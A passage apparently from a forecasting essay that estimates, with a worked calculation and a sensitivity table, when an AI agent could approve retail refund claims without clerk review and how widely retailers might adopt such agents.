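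1. **Accuracy.** A clerk needs 3 minutes to check a claim, which costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. A wrong decision costs $40 on average. The agent can therefore work unchecked once its error rate is below 1.50/40, or 3.75%. It now errs on 10% of claims, and the rate halves every 8 months, so the wait is 8 × log₂(10/3.75), or about 11 months.
2. **Connection.** Linking the agent to the order and payment systems takes 9 months, including the security review.
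3. **Trial.** For 6 months the agent proposes decisions and clerks make them.
4. **Approval.** The finance and legal departments take 3 months, and start only when the trial is over and the error rate is low enough.

The trial can't begin before the connection exists, but the model improves in the meantime. The total wait in months is

max(connection + trial, accuracy) + approval = max(9 + 6, 11) + 3 = 18

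which gives June 2028. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Wait (months) | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | June 2028 |
| Agent is already accurate enough | 18 | June 2028 |
| Error rate halves every 16 months instead of 8 | 26 | February 2029 |
| Coding agents cut the connection to 3 months | 14 | February 2028 |
| Fraud doubles the average cost of a mistake to $80 | 22 | October 2028 |
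| Connection, trial and approval each take 50% longer | 27 | March 2029 |

Faster progress in accuracy doesn't bring the date forward, but slower progress can delay it. If coding agents shorten the connection, accuracy becomes the bottleneck and the trend in the error rate starts to matter again. For that reason, the saving in that row is four months rather than six.

The trial lasts six months to cover the returns after Christmas. If the agent's true error rate were 3%, about 1,400 claims would be enough to show that it was below 3.75%, and a retailer with 200 claims a day would need only a week to collect them. Even six months can't show how the agent copes with fraud, because nobody has a reason to attack an agent that can't yet pay. The $100 limit reduces the possible losses from fraud, and the retailer would probably add a cap on the total paid out each day. Refunds are probably outside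 the AI Act's high-risk categories, so the postponement in Europe doesn't affect this date.

Wide adoption would come much later. Suppose one retailer in 20 has such an agent by mid-2028, and the rest follow at 0.5 a year, the rate at which American and British firms have taken up AI. Half would then have one about six years later, around mid-2034. If the connection became a standard product that any retailer could switch on, the rate might be well above 0.5. At a rate of 1, half would have one by mid-2031.
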